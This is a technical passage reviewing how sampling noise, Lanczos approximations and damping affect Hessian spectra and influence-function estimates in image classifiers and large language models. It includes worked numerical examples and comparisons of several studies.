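Testing a direction proposed in advance is much easier than finding one. Suppose a researcher has a candidate from theory or separate data, and it happens to be the direction of the spike at 0.9. One Hessian-vector product gives the measured curvature along it. With $\sigma=1$ and a million weights, the noise in that measurement has a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so the curvature of 0.9 is easy to detect, even though the top eigenvector of the same matrix has almost no overlap with the spike.

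## How much do Hessian directions change with the data sample?

Tatzel and colleagues found the tenfold inflation of curvature in an experiment where little besides the choice of images could change the estimate. They trained ALL-CNN-C, a convolutional network with about 1.4 million weights, on 40,000 images from CIFAR-100. They left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and kept the trained weights fixed. They then took the top 100 eigenvectors from one batch of 512 images and measured the curvature along them on every other batch in the training set, nearly 80 in total. They did this for three starting batches.

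The inflation appeared only on the batch that supplied the eigenvectors. On the other batches, the curvature along the same directions was close to its value for the full training set. Tatzel and colleagues explain this as regression to the mean. Students picked for having the highest marks in one exam will usually average lower in the next, because luck helped some of them get picked. Likewise, the top eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss on one batch has the most curvature, and part of that curvature comes from the particular images in the batch.

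The argument can be made exact. Let the second batch have the matrix $\tilde H$, with eigenvalues $\tilde\lambda_p$ and eigenvectors $\tilde u_p$. Along an eigenvector $u_i$ of the first batch, the second batch has curvature

$$u_i^\top\tilde H u_i=\sum_p\tilde\lambda_p\,\Omega_{ip},\qquad \Omega_{ip}=(u_i^\top\tilde u_p)^2.$$

The weights $\Omega_{ip}$ are overlaps and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the second batch's eigenvalues. Suppose both batches have eigenvalues 10, 4 and 0, and the first batch's top eigenvector has overlaps of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.55 with the second batch's eigenvectors. Its curvature is 10 on the first batch but only $2+1+0=3$ on the second. The real batches had very similar eigenvalues, so most of the drop had to come from eigenvectors pointing in different directions rather than from smaller eigenvalues in the second batch. The same averaging makes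 a batch's flattest directions less flat on other data.

The size of the drop also limits how well the directions can agree. Suppose two batches have the same eigenvalues, and the curvature along $u_i$ falls to a tenth of $\lambda_i$ when measured on the second batch. The second batch's first $i$ eigenvalues are all at least $\lambda_i$, and none of its eigenvalues is negative, so the overlaps of $u_i$ with that batch's first $i$ eigenvectors add up to at most 0.1. The top eigenvector therefore has an overlap of at most 0.1 with its counterpart, and at least 90% of the 100th eigenvector's squared length lies outside the other batch's top-100 subspace.

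With batches of 2,048 images, the inflation was smaller and the eigenvectors agreed better, but both problems remained. Tatzel and colleagues also compared K-FAC matrices from batches of 8, 32, 128 and 512, and found that larger batches narrowed the gap between the top directions' curvature on the batch and their curvature on other images. Curvature on the batch fell, because a direction needed high curvature on more images at once to rank near the top, while curvature on other images rose because larger batches gave better directions.

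The inflation also depends on the network and the stage of training. In ALL-CNN-C, the relative error in curvature grew during training from around 1% or less to about ten times the true value. A small-batch estimate of the curvature can therefore be accurate early in training but poor at the end, when researchers usually compute influence scores or look for meaningful directions. In nine simple convolutional networks of different widths and depths, the error tended to increase with the number of weights. A wide residual network had even larger inflation along its first few eigenvectors, but it fell off faster further down the spectrum.

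### Directions from one batch, curvature from another

Tatzel and colleagues propose taking the directions from one batch and measuring the curvature along them on another, which removes the bias. This roughly doubles the computation at a given batch size, so they halved the method's batch size in their comparisons.

One test used conjugate gradients, a method that minimises a quadratic approximation of the loss one direction at a time. Each step is the slope along the direction divided by the curvature. With a single batch of 1,024 images, all five runs improved the network at first but quickly diverged. With two batches of 512, the runs were much more stable, even without damping. The difference mainly reflects errors in the slope rather than the curvature. These errors made most of the single-batch steps point the wrong way, and the inflated curvature helped by shortening those steps.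 The single-batch runs reached a slightly better peak, which Tatzel and colleagues attribute to computing the directions from twice as many images.

The Laplace approximation uses the inverse of the curvature to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are. It is a cleaner test because only errors in the curvature matter. On CIFAR-10, the single-batch version performed erratically when the added damping-like constant was small. The two-batch version closely matched the results from all 40,000 training images, and the method also worked for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet.

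Conjugate gradients diverged after about ten steps on the full training set, but were stable when half the images were used for the directions and the other half for the step sizes. Tatzel and colleagues suggest that the training set may behave like one large batch from the data distribution, with the same bias, and that the steps may have gone beyond the region where the quadratic approximation holds. Only the second explanation can account for a rise in the training loss itself, because the full training set has no sampling error for that loss.

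A second batch corrects the eigenvalues but leaves the directions unchanged, so it can't recover a hidden direction. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, also re-estimates the eigenvalues, but it does so to fix an error in K-FAC's layer-by-layer formula. According to Tatzel and colleagues, EK-FAC's correction does not remove the sampling bias.

### Do real networks follow the random-matrix model?

In the basic spike model, an outlier eigenvalue exceeds its true value by an amount proportional to $1/B$, where $B$ is the batch size, while the edge of the bulk shrinks as $1/\sqrt B$. Granziol and colleagues tested the formula for the largest eigenvalue on VGG-16, a network with 15.3 million weights, as it trained on CIFAR-100. They predicted the largest eigenvalue for batches of 128 from the largest eigenvalue on the full training set and a separate estimate of the noise level.

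The predictions were within one standard deviation of the average over ten batches. A version of the formula designed for the Gauss-Newton matrix fitted better than the one for symmetric noise. Falling within one standard deviation is a fairly lenient test, because the top eigenvalue varied a lot between batches, and Granziol and colleagues estimated the theory's error at about 30% for batches this small. But the model also correctly predicted a change during training. The noise level rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall, and the batch eigenvalues moved further from the full-set value, much as the inflation grew in ALL-CNN-C.

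Baskerville and colleagues ran a more demanding test. Their more general model predicts that the $i$-th outlier depends on batch size as

$$\hat\lambda_i(B)\approx\theta_i+\frac{\alpha}{B^{\upsilon}}+\frac{\beta}{B^{2\upsilon}}\left(\frac1{\theta_i}+\frac{\gamma}{\theta_i^2}\right).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the true eigenvalue, $\alpha$ is the mean of the noise eigenvalues, $\beta$ measures their spread, and $\gamma$ reflects the bulk of the true Hessian. Each outlier has its own $\theta_i$, but all outliers must share the same $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\upsilon$. The basic spike formula is the special case with $\alpha=\gamma=0$ and $\upsilon=1/2$.

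They computed the top five outliers over a range of batch sizes, with ten random batches at each size, and fitted the formula to the averages. They repeated this throughout the training of three networks and judged the fits from plots.

| Network and data | Before training | During training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28×10, CIFAR-100 | Excellent | Reasonable | Good |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Excellent | Reasonable until about epoch 225 | Almost complete failure |
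| Small fully connected network, MNIST | Excellent | Poor from the first epoch | Poor |

The formula had nine adjustable numbers for each fit, so its failures suggest that an assumption is wrong, but they don't show which one. The noise might not simply shrink as the batch grows, the true Hessian might have too much structure besides a few outliers, or the noise eigenvectors might not be spread evenly over the weights. Baskerville and colleagues conjecture that the model works best for networks with smoother loss surfaces, and that the MNIST network may be too small for it.

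Even where the fit was good, two fitted values were odd. The best exponent was generally not $1/2$, although the variance of each Hessian entry should fall as $1/B$ when the examples are independent and the batch is a small part of the data. The fitted mean $\alpha$ also grew during training, although sampling errors average to zero in every entry, so their eigenvalues should also average to zero. Noise of the Gauss-Newton type might explain both. For a spike $\ell$ and $c$ weights per example, the measured eigenvalue is $\ell+c+c/(\ell-1)$. The term $c$ raises every outlier by the same amount and shrinks as $1/B$ instead of $1/\sqrt B$.

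The bulk fits the standard theory less well. In *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, Granziol (2020) compared the spectra of VGG-16 and a 110-layer residual network with the two most common random-matrix laws. The Hessian spectrum had a sharp peak at zero, a lopsided bulk, and outliers on both sides, rather than a semicircle shape. The Gauss-Newton matrix is usually compared with the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes the bulk of a sample covariance matrix's spectrum. When there are more weights than examples, this law gives a gap between the zero eigenvalues and the bulk. In the earlier case of four weights per example, the gap runs from 0 to 1. The VGG-16 Gauss-Newton spectrum had no gap. Most of its nonzero eigenvalues were close to zero, and their density fell rapidly farther from zero.

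The networks' finite size is unlikely to be the reason. For a network with $P$ weights, the error in convergence to these laws is of order $P^{-1/4}$, which is about 2% for ten million weights. Granziol got a much closer match from products of several random matrices and from random matrices with most entries set to zero. Both produce a sharp peak at the origin.

These comparisons are evidence against theories that treat the whole Hessian of a trained network as a standard random matrix. They are weaker evidence against using random matrices to model sampling noise, the difference between a batch Hessian and the full one. A full Hessian with most of its eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers is roughly what the spike model assumes. But the basic formulas also require the noise to have a particular shape, and the poor fits late in training suggest that it often doesn't.

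### Why classifiers have outliers

*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) cites earlier findings that the number of outliers often equals the number of classes. In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, Papyan (2019) attributes the outliers to a second-moment matrix of gradients, which earlier work had described as a covariance. Unlike a covariance, a second moment is computed without subtracting the mean gradient, so any direction that the gradients of a class share adds to the curvature.

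In a simplified case with 100 equally common classes and 10,000 weights, suppose each example's gradient is its class mean plus random scatter with variance 1 in every direction. If the class means are perpendicular and each has a squared length of 200, the second moment is $200/100+1=3$ along each mean and 1 in directions perpendicular to all of them. The spectrum then has 100 outliers, one per class. In real networks, the means have further structure. Granziol and colleagues summarise the work as showing that differences across pairs of classes produce a small cluster of eigenvalues between the outliers and the bulk, while scatter within classes produces the main bulk.

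Papyan used class averages like these to predict the size of the outliers and approximate the subspace they span, without computing any eigenvectors. Class averages avoid the selection that inflates a batch's top eigenvalues, because computing them involves no search for steep directions. If the class averages and the top eigenvectors agree, noise is an unlikely explanation.

The class structure may also help explain why the directions in ALL-CNN-C replicated poorly. A batch of 512 CIFAR-100 images has only about five per class. In the simplified example, averaging five gradients leaves scatter with a squared length of $10{,}000/5=2{,}000$, ten times that of the class mean, so the averaged direction has an overlap of about 0.09 with the true one. The overlap rises to 0.29 with 20 images per class, as in a batch of 2,048, and to 0.89 with 400 per class, as in the full training set.

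Outliers that persist across batch sizes are evidence of signal, because outliers caused by noise keep shrinking as the batch grows. Repeating the measurement on different batches of 512 also rules out single odd images as the cause. About 99% of the other batches won't contain a given image, and it contributes 78 times less to the full training set than to a batch. Persistence is weaker evidence about the data distribution, because a quirk shared by many training images would produce outliers in batches of any size.

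### Which features survive a new sample?

The number of outliers and the subspace they span are the features most likely to replicate across batches, if each batch has enough examples of each class. The evidence for the subspace is mostly indirect. Class averages approximate it, and *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* cites a finding that it roughly contains the gradients used in training, which come from a different batch at each step. A direct test would add up all the overlaps between the outlier subspaces of two batches. Tatzel and colleagues plotted the individual overlaps but did not report this sum. Their tenfold inflation, with 100 classes and only 512 images, implies that at least the weakest of the top 100 directions mostly fail to replicate.

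Single eigenvectors are less reliable, because those with outlier eigenvalues of similar size can mix. Eigenvalues also change systematically with batch size, so sharpness values from different batch sizes are not directly comparable. The edge of the bulk is the least informative feature, since it depends heavily on the amount of data. A researcher who keeps every direction beyond the edge will therefore keep a different set at each batch size.

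## How reliable are Hessian spectra of large language models?

The Hessian of a language model with 120 billion weights has more than $10^{22}$ entries, so researchers estimate its spectrum from a small number of Hessian-vector products, usually with stochastic Lanczos quadrature. The algorithm and the arithmetic add their own errors to the sampling noise.

### From products to a spectrum

The Lanczos method starts with a random vector $q_1$ of length 1. Each step multiplies the current vector by the Hessian, subtracts the parts of the result that lie along the current and previous vectors, and rescales the remainder to length 1:

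$$\beta_{k+1}q_{k+1}=Hq_k-\alpha_kq_k-\beta_kq_{k-1},\qquad \alpha_k=q_k^\top Hq_k.$$

Here $\beta_{k+1}$ is the length of the remainder before rescaling. After $m$ steps, the $\alpha$ values on the diagonal and the $\beta$ values beside it form a small $m\times m$ matrix. Its eigenvalues, called Ritz values, estimate the Hessian's eigenvalues. Each Ritz value has a weight, the squared first entry of its eigenvector, which estimates the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues that lie nearby.

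Suppose a Hessian has eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0, and the starting vector has equal components along the three eigenvectors. Two steps give

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.67&4.50\\4.50&6.73\end{pmatrix},$$

with Ritz values of 9.95 and 0.45 and weights of 0.34 and 0.66. The method has almost found the outlier at 10, which makes up a third of the spectrum, and has merged the other two eigenvalues into one value near their average. Larger matrices behave similarly: isolated eigenvalues at the ends of the spectrum emerge first, and the crowded middle takes many more steps.

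The result is a set of spikes, which researchers can average over several starting vectors. To get a smooth density, they replace each spike with a narrow bell curve, as *WinQ* (2026) describes for language models. They choose the width of these curves, so the width of a peak in a published plot may come from the smoothing.

### Probes matter less than steps

The starting vectors are the random probes. A probe's components along the eigenvectors are never exactly equal, which makes the weights random. Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021), in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*, derive the exact distribution of the weight that one probe gives to a fraction $p$ of the $n$ eigenvalues. Its mean is $p$ and its variance is

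$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{n+2}.$$

In a model with 160 million parameters, a one-probe estimate of the weight of half the spectrum has a standard deviation of only 0.006 percentage points. For a single outlier, the standard deviation is about 1.4 times the weight itself, so the weight estimated from one probe cannot distinguish one outlier from two or three close together. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of probes, as *Make the most of what you have* (2025) notes, so measuring an outlier's weight to within 10% would take about 200 probes. The outlier's position is much less sensitive to the choice of probe.

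The number of steps is usually the bigger limitation. Chen and colleagues measure the error as the average distance that eigenvalues would have to move to turn the estimated spectrum into the true one. They prove that, apart from the probe error, this distance is less than $12/(2m-1)$ of the spectrum's full range after $m$ steps. The bound is 63% for ten steps, which is a very weak guarantee, and 0.5% for 1,200 steps. It covers the worst case, and the estimates converge faster for many spectra.

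In *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) conclude by a similar measure that one probe usually gives one or two correct digits, but they warn against relying on a single probe for other purposes. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) also find one probe sufficient for a language model with 150 million weights. Their rule of thumb is that $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $1/m^2$ of the largest one, so ten steps miss the detail below about 1% of it.

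### Choosing the step size

Software can compute a Hessian-vector product without approximation by differentiating the gradient a second time. This takes extra memory, and it does not work with the standard software for splitting large models across many processors. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, therefore use finite differences, taking the gradient a step $\varepsilon$ to either side of the trained weights $\theta$ along the vector $v$:

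$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Truncation error, which arises because the gradient does not change in a perfectly straight line between the two points, grows with the square of the step size. Rounding error grows as the step shrinks, because the two gradients become nearly equal and subtracting them cancels most of their correct digits. Granziol and Juarev bound the total by

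$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\,T+O\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}}{\varepsilon}\,G\right),$$

where $G$ is the length of the gradient, $T$ measures how sharply the gradient bends along $v$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}$ is the relative precision of the arithmetic. The best step is about $(\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}G/T)^{1/3}$. The table shows both errors for $G=T=1$, taking the unknown constant in the rounding term as 1.

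| Step size | Truncation | Rounding, 32-bit | Rounding, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0017 | 0.0000012 | 0.039 |
| 0.01 | 0.000017 | 0.000012 | 0.39 |
| 0.001 | 0.00000017 | 0.00012 | 3.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000000017 | 0.0012 | 39 |

For 32-bit arithmetic, Granziol and Juarev put the best step between 0.001 and 0.01, with typical errors around 0.00001. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps only two or three significant digits. Its best step is around 0.1, and its typical error is around 0.01.

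They tested a range of step sizes on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 1,000 examples from the Pile, the dataset it was trained on. Clear outliers appeared for steps between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the outliers vanished and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. A researcher who tried only one of these two step sizes might wrongly conclude that the model has no outliers. Storing the Lanczos vectors in bfloat16 made little difference, as long as the other Lanczos calculations stayed in 32-bit precision.

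The steps that worked were smaller than the general estimate for 32-bit arithmetic, possibly because $T$ was much larger than $G$. Because of the cube root, lowering the best step from 0.005 to 0.0003 would take a $T$ several thousand times as large as $G$. No single step size suits every model, so it is safest to try several and look for a range where the spectrum stays the same. For the larger Pythia-1.4B, the spectrum was fairly consistent between steps of 0.0001 and 0.001. Granziol and Juarev infer that larger models have more stable curvature, but two models are little evidence for a trend.

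The error bound also leaves out the rounding of the weights, which can erase much of a very small step. If a step of 0.00001 is spread over 160 million weights, a typical weight moves by about $8\times10^{-10}$. Near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $19\times10^{-10}$ apart, so most weights of that size would round back to their old values. The problem is worse in larger models because the same step is spread over more weights.

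### Ghost eigenvalues

In exact arithmetic, every Lanczos vector is perpendicular to all earlier ones, even though each step subtracts only the components along the previous two. *Numerical determination of partial spectrum of Hermitian matrices using a Lanczos method* (2012) explains that rounding errors bring back small components of the early vectors, which the basic method does not remove. Repeated multiplication by the Hessian then amplifies the components along steep directions, and the method reports a second copy, known as a ghost, of an eigenvalue it has already found.

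*The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) describes Christopher Paige's result that the Lanczos vectors stop being perpendicular just as a Ritz value converges to a true eigenvalue. Large outliers converge first, so they tend to be the first to acquire ghosts, which are extra copies of the same eigenvalue. According to a theorem by Anne Greenbaum, these copies cluster tightly around true eigenvalues, and the total weight of each cluster is nearly correct. Ghosts therefore distort the overall density little, but counting spikes can overcount the outliers. Finite-difference errors also push the copies apart, so they can look like separate eigenvalues.

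The remedy is re-orthogonalisation, subtracting from each new vector its components along all earlier ones. This requires storing every vector. Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes for 1,200 steps on their 150-million-weight model. For a model with 120 billion weights, a single vector takes 480 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) compared the two approaches on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Without re-orthogonalisation, several ghosts appeared within 25 steps, although the range of the spectrum and the shape of the bulk were preserved. Granziol therefore recommends fewer than 20 steps and often uses ten for the largest models. Meterez and colleagues found that the basic recurrence lost accuracy at around 100 steps, and that higher precision did not help. Stopping early avoids ghosts but leaves most of the spectrum unresolved.

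### Spectra at 70 and 120 billion weights

Granziol's paper introduces HessFormer, software that uses exact Hessian-vector products rather than finite differences. Granziol applied it to a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with ten Lanczos steps and one probe. On a 1% sample of a news dataset, one Ritz value was close to zero and had almost all the weight. The other nine ranged from about −72,160 to 23,686 and together had less than a billionth of the weight. These results give a rough idea of the most extreme curvatures, but almost no information about the shape of the bulk of the spectrum.

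Even these ten values may include a ghost. The second most negative, −71,472, was within 1% of the most negative. Its weight was only $1.2\times10^{-15}$, whereas a single eigenvalue among 70 billion should have a weight of around $1.4\times10^{-11}$. A random probe would give a real eigenvalue a weight this small less than 1% of the time.

Granziol also considers whether the value near zero, about $10^{-6}$, means that the Hessian has exactly flat directions or only nearly flat ones. The calculation cannot distinguish the two, because its rounding error scales with the eigenvalue largest in magnitude. At 32-bit precision, an eigenvalue of −72,160 implies rounding errors of around 0.004, thousands of times larger than $10^{-6}$.

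Granziol and Juarev also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-weight open model. They used 64-token sequences from WikiText-2, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, and a step size of 0.0001. They ran ten Lanczos steps without re-orthogonalisation. The spectrum contained extremely large negative eigenvalues, which they take as a sign that the model had not memorised this text. They call the plot only indicative, partly because they do not know the model's training data.

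They also lacked the resources to repeat the calculation with different amounts of data, which is a serious gap because sampling noise alone can produce negative eigenvalues. The step size is also a concern, because a step of 0.0001 spread over 120 billion weights moves a typical weight by only $3\times10^{-10}$, a change that would usually be lost to rounding in a 32-bit weight near 0.02. The large negative eigenvalues of the 70-billion-weight model are more credible, because they came from exact Hessian-vector products and persisted when Granziol used more data.

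Using 1,200 Lanczos steps with full re-orthogonalisation, Meterez and colleagues resolved eigenvalues across six orders of magnitude, and their method closely reproduced known artificial spectra. In models trained with small and medium batches, they found a group of large eigenvalues about as numerous as the 8,192 vocabulary entries, followed by a long tail. This group resembles the class outliers in image classifiers, since predicting the next token means choosing among vocabulary entries. Ten Lanczos steps cannot reveal a group of that size because they return at most ten values.

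### Does more data change the spectrum?

Two of these studies seem to disagree about sampling noise. Granziol found that Pythia-12B's negative eigenvalues disappeared when the Hessian was computed on a larger sample of the Pile. With Wikipedia text, more data shrank all the eigenvalues, but large negative ones remained. Granziol and Juarev increased their Pile sample for Pythia-160M by a factor of 30 and saw no meaningful change in the spectrum. They concluded that the Hessian's entries vary little from sample to sample.

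| | Granziol | Granziol and Juarev | Meterez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-12B | Pythia-160M | 150 million weights |
| Increase in data | Larger share of the Pile | 1% to 30% of a Pile subset | 10 to 100 million tokens |
| Lanczos method | 20 steps, no re-orthogonalisation | Full re-orthogonalisation | 1,200 steps, full re-orthogonalisation |
| Effect of more data | Negative eigenvalues disappeared | Little change | No significant change |

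The source of the text can't explain the disagreement, because both Pythia studies used the Pile. It may explain why the Pythia-12B results differ between the Pile and Wikipedia. Granziol treats Wikipedia as text the model was not trained on, although the Pile includes English Wikipedia. Still, training did not minimise the loss on Wikipedia alone, so that loss can have real negative curvature, which would remain however much Wikipedia text was used to estimate it.

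The range of sample sizes is a more likely explanation. In the basic noise model, 30 times as much data makes the noise bulk about 5.5 times narrower, so the change would have been obvious if noise had dominated the smaller Pythia-160M sample. That sample already had 1,000 texts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or up to about two million tokens in total. Meterez and colleagues also started with a large sample of ten million tokens. Researchers who start with much less data could still see noise disappear as the sample grows.

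Model size could have the same effect. If each Hessian entry were equally noisy in both models, the noise bulk would be almost nine times wider in Pythia-12B, which has about 75 times as many weights. Matching the smaller model's noise would then take about 75 times as much data. But the noise per entry may well fall as models grow, and neither study measured this. Granziol's smaller samples most likely had too little data for a model of that size, but the results can't separate the two factors. A direct test would compute both models' spectra on the same series of Pile samples, with the same number of steps and full re-orthogonalisation.

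However, negative eigenvalues are not always noise. Meterez and colleagues found them in their model's Hessian using ten million tokens. After they rescaled the Hessian to account for the optimiser, some of the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones. A growing number of outliers is not always a sign of real structure, either. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, Granziol saw more outliers as the news sample grew. Real spikes may have emerged from the noise, but without re-orthogonalisation some of the extra outliers could be ghosts.

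None of these comparisons tested whether the eigenvectors stayed the same. The eigenvectors may have changed, since Tatzel and colleagues found that image batches with very similar eigenvalues had different top eigenvectors.

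## What happens to the error when curvature is inverted?

Influence functions weight flat directions most heavily, and sampling error in those directions tends to be largest relative to the true curvature. An error too small to matter for a sharpness measure can therefore change an influence score severalfold.

### The error of a damped inverse

Let $G$ be the true curvature matrix and $\hat G=G+E$ the estimate. Adding damping $\lambda$ gives $A=G+\lambda I$ and $\hat A=\hat G+\lambda I$, which still differ by $E$. Multiplying $A-\hat A=-E$ by $\hat A^{-1}$ on the left and by $A^{-1}$ on the right gives

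$$\hat A^{-1}-A^{-1}=-\hat A^{-1}\,E\,A^{-1}.$$

This holds exactly, however large the error is. If neither $G$ nor $\hat G$ has negative eigenvalues, each of the two inverses stretches a vector by at most $1/\lambda$, so

$$\|\hat A^{-1}-A^{-1}\|\le\frac{\|E\|}{\lambda^2}.$$

Only the flattest directions come close to this limit. In a direction with curvature $\mu$ and damping $\lambda$, a small error $e$ changes the inverse by about $e/(\mu+\lambda)^2$. Without damping, an error of 0.005 changes the inverse by 0.00005 if the true curvature is 10, but by at least 33 if it is 0.01.

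The condition on negative eigenvalues matters because noise can make an estimated eigenvalue negative enough to nearly cancel the damping. An estimated eigenvalue of −0.099 plus damping of 0.1 leaves 0.001, whose inverse is 1,000. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this problem because it has no negative eigenvalues.

An influence score multiplies the inverse curvature matrix by a query gradient and a training gradient. Zhang and Amiri (2025) point out in *Toward Efficient Influence Function* that the score's error is therefore at most the inverse's error times the lengths of the two gradients. Such worst-case bounds can be poor predictors of practical performance. Zhang and Amiri's bound for compressing gradients with a Gaussian projection grows with the square of the number of weights, while their bound for keeping a random subset of the gradient's entries does not grow with the number of weights.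 Yet when they used both methods to find mislabelled examples in a paraphrase dataset, the detection scores were 0.823 and 0.825.

### Unbiased curvature, biased inverse

If the true curvature in one direction is 0.01, and half of all batches estimate it as 0.015 and the other half as 0.005, the estimate is right on average. The inverse should be 100, but it comes out as 67 or 200, with a mean of 133. Underestimating the curvature raises the inverse more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For equally likely errors of $\pm e$ around a true curvature $\mu$, the mean inverse is too large by a factor of $1/(1-e^2/\mu^2)$, so an error of half the curvature inflates it by a third and an error of a tenth by only 1%.

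Averaging the inverse curvatures of many batches converges to 133, whereas averaging the curvatures before inverting gives 100. LiSSA mostly avoids this bias because it never inverts a single batch's curvature. It multiplies terms from independent batches, and the mean of such a product is the product of the means. Averaging LiSSA runs, as Koh and Liang did, therefore removes the noise and leaves only the bias from stopping early.

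With many weights, the inflation can be large even when every matrix entry is fairly accurate. Dereziński, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse sketches with small inversion bias*, call this effect inversion bias and quote the exact result for Gaussian data. If $\hat G$ is the sample covariance of $n$ Gaussian gradients with $p$ weights and mean zero, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat G^{-1}\big]=\frac{n}{n-p-1}\,G^{-1}\qquad\text{for }n\ge p+2.$$

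For 500 weights, the inverse of the estimated curvature is on average 5% too large with 10,000 examples, twice the correct size with 1,000, and six times the correct size with 600. With fewer than 500 examples, the estimate has no inverse.

The factor is the same for every direction, so a single rescaling corrects the bias. But this depends on the Gaussian assumption. Dereziński and colleagues show that a similar rescaling nearly removes the bias when each row of the sample is a dense random mixture of all the data. They also prove that sampling individual rows generally leaves a larger bias, even with a standard scheme that favours the most important rows. A batch of training data consists of individual examples, so the bias it produces can differ between directions.

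Suppose only one of 100 training examples has curvature along some direction, and the curvature averages 1 over the full training set. With damping of 0.1, the correct inverse is 0.91. Nine in ten batches of 10 examples miss that example, so their estimated curvature is zero and its damped inverse is 10. The mean inverse over all batches is 9.0, about ten times too large. If all examples had the same curvature along the direction, the batch inverses would be correct. Batch estimates can therefore exaggerate the influence of rare examples in particular.

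Large networks have many such false zeros, so most of the gradient of an example outside the batch may lie in directions where the batch has no curvature. In those directions, the score is just the inner product of the two gradients divided by $\lambda$.

### What damping costs

In the one-direction example, damping of 0.1 changes the two possible inverses from 67 and 200 to 8.7 and 9.5. Both are within about 5% of the correct damped inverse, and the inversion bias shrinks to 0.2%. But damping also reduces the direction's weight from 100 to 9, while it reduces the weight of a direction with curvature 1 only from 1 to 0.91.

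| Damping | Inverse from the two batches | Correct damped inverse | Typical distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 or 200 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.004 | 53 or 111 | 71 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 or 9.5 | 9.1 | 91 |

The last column gives the root-mean-square error against the undamped inverse. That error is lowest here with damping of about 0.004, which is close to the size of the curvature error. Damping of 0.1 gives more repeatable results, but they are further from the undamped inverse than the results with no damping.

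Stopping an iterative method early has a similar effect. The error bound that Zhu and Cangelosi give for LiSSA shrinks by a constant factor with each step, and that factor is closest to 1 in the flattest direction. If the steepest curvature is 1 and the flattest is 0.01, getting within 10% of the correct inverse in the flat direction takes about 230 steps without damping. Until then, the method gives that direction too little weight. Damping of 0.1 reduces this to about 22 steps, but the method then converges to the damped inverse.

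### Effective dimension

Damping also reduces the number of directions that contribute to inversion bias. The effective dimension counts them:

$$d_\lambda=\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\lambda}.$$

A direction adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension if its curvature is much larger than the damping, one half if the two are equal, and nearly 0 if its curvature is much smaller. If a model has 100 weights, with curvature 1 in 10 directions and 0.01 in the other 90, its effective dimension is 100 without damping, about 55 with damping of 0.01, and about 17 with damping of 0.1.

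Zhang and Pilanci (2023) prove in *Optimal Shrinkage for Distributed Second-Order Optimization* that multiplying the sample curvature by $1/(1-d_\lambda/n)$ before adding the damping removes the bias as $n$ and $p$ grow together. They use this to combine Newton steps from many machines that each hold part of the data, and report much faster convergence than plain averaging gives.

Rearranging their formula shows the effect of leaving out the correction. With 110 examples for the 100-weight model and a damping of 0.01, the correction factor is about 2. The inverse computed from the raw sample with damping of 0.005 is therefore, on average, about twice the inverse of the true matrix with damping of 0.01. Compared with the true matrix at the same damping of 0.005, the weight of each steep direction doubles, from 1 to 2, while the weight of each flat one rises by only half, from 67 to 100. Sampling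 noise inflates every direction's weight and also acts like extra damping, so it can change a ranking even on average.

This correction is hard to apply to neural networks. Its proof assumes fewer weights than examples, and *Newton Meets Marchenko-Pastur* (2024) notes that computing the effective dimension exactly essentially requires inverting the Hessian. Zhang and Pilanci instead estimate the effective dimension from the data on each machine.

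### When do rankings survive?

Many uses of influence functions need only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by the same factor, as in the Gaussian case, does not change that order, but the remaining random error can.

In the earlier example with 500 weights, 1,000 Gaussian gradients and no damping, the scores can be scaled to run from −1 to 1, like correlations, and corrected for the twofold inflation. Each score then has a random error of about 0.045 if its gradients are independent of the sample. Two unrelated training examples with true scores of 0.5 and 0.2 almost never swap ranks, but two with true scores of 0.03 and 0.01 do so more than a third of the time. Two random directions in 500 dimensions typically have a score of about 0.045 in magnitude, so for most training examples the noise is about as large as the score. The top of the ranking can therefore be reliable while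 the rest is mostly noise. This fits Koh and Liang's finding that a single noisy run still identified the most influential examples.

Damping changes rankings in a different way. Suppose the query gradient is $(1,1)$ and the curvature is 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. Training example A has gradient $(80,0)$ and example B has gradient $(0,1)$.

| Curvature used for the flat axis | A, no damping | B, no damping | A, damping 0.1 | B, damping 0.1 |
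|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 (true) | 80 | 100 | 73 | 9.1 |
| 0.015 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 8.7 |
| 0.005 | 80 | 200 | 73 | 9.5 |

Without damping, B should rank first, but it randomly drops to second on half of the batches, which repeating the calculation would show. With damping, A ranks far ahead on every batch because damping almost removes the flat axis's contribution. Repeating the calculation cannot reveal that damping changed the order, so agreement between repeats is not evidence that they give the correct undamped ranking.

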